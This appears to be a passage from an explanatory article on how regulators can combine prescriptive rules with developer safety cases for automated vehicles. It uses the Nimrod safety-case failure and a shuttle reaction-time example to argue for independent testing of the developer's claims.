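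HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) advised against prescriptive approval for low-speed vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard way to show it was safe. A safety case instead lets each developer use the methods that suit its design. It can also cover the whole path from sensor to brakes, including the learned component, without the regulator needing to know in advance how that component will work.

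But the developer chooses the claims, collects the evidence and has a product to sell. This can have fatal results, as it did in 2006, when a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved. Several organisations had been involved in the safety case, but nobody had questioned it hard enough.

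A regulator therefore needs staff who can find the weak assumption in a long technical argument, and enough access to the evidence to test it. For a learned driving system, they may need to replay crowded scenes and measure the slowest responses independently. If the company keeps its safety case confidential, as companies often do, outsiders can't check it for flaws the regulator missed.

Regulators can combine the two approaches. The EU's approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, already supplement performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation. China's representative said the country's national rules would add more detailed provisions to the UN text, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

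A sensible combination for time limits would require the developer to derive the limit and then meet it. The shuttle company would have to publish its 0.51-second deadline and the 8-metre view it is based on. An independent laboratory could then measure the delay in crowded scenes, and an inspector could measure the view along the route. If an update raised the delay to 0.6 seconds, the company would have to slow the shuttle down or take it off the road until it had fixed the software.
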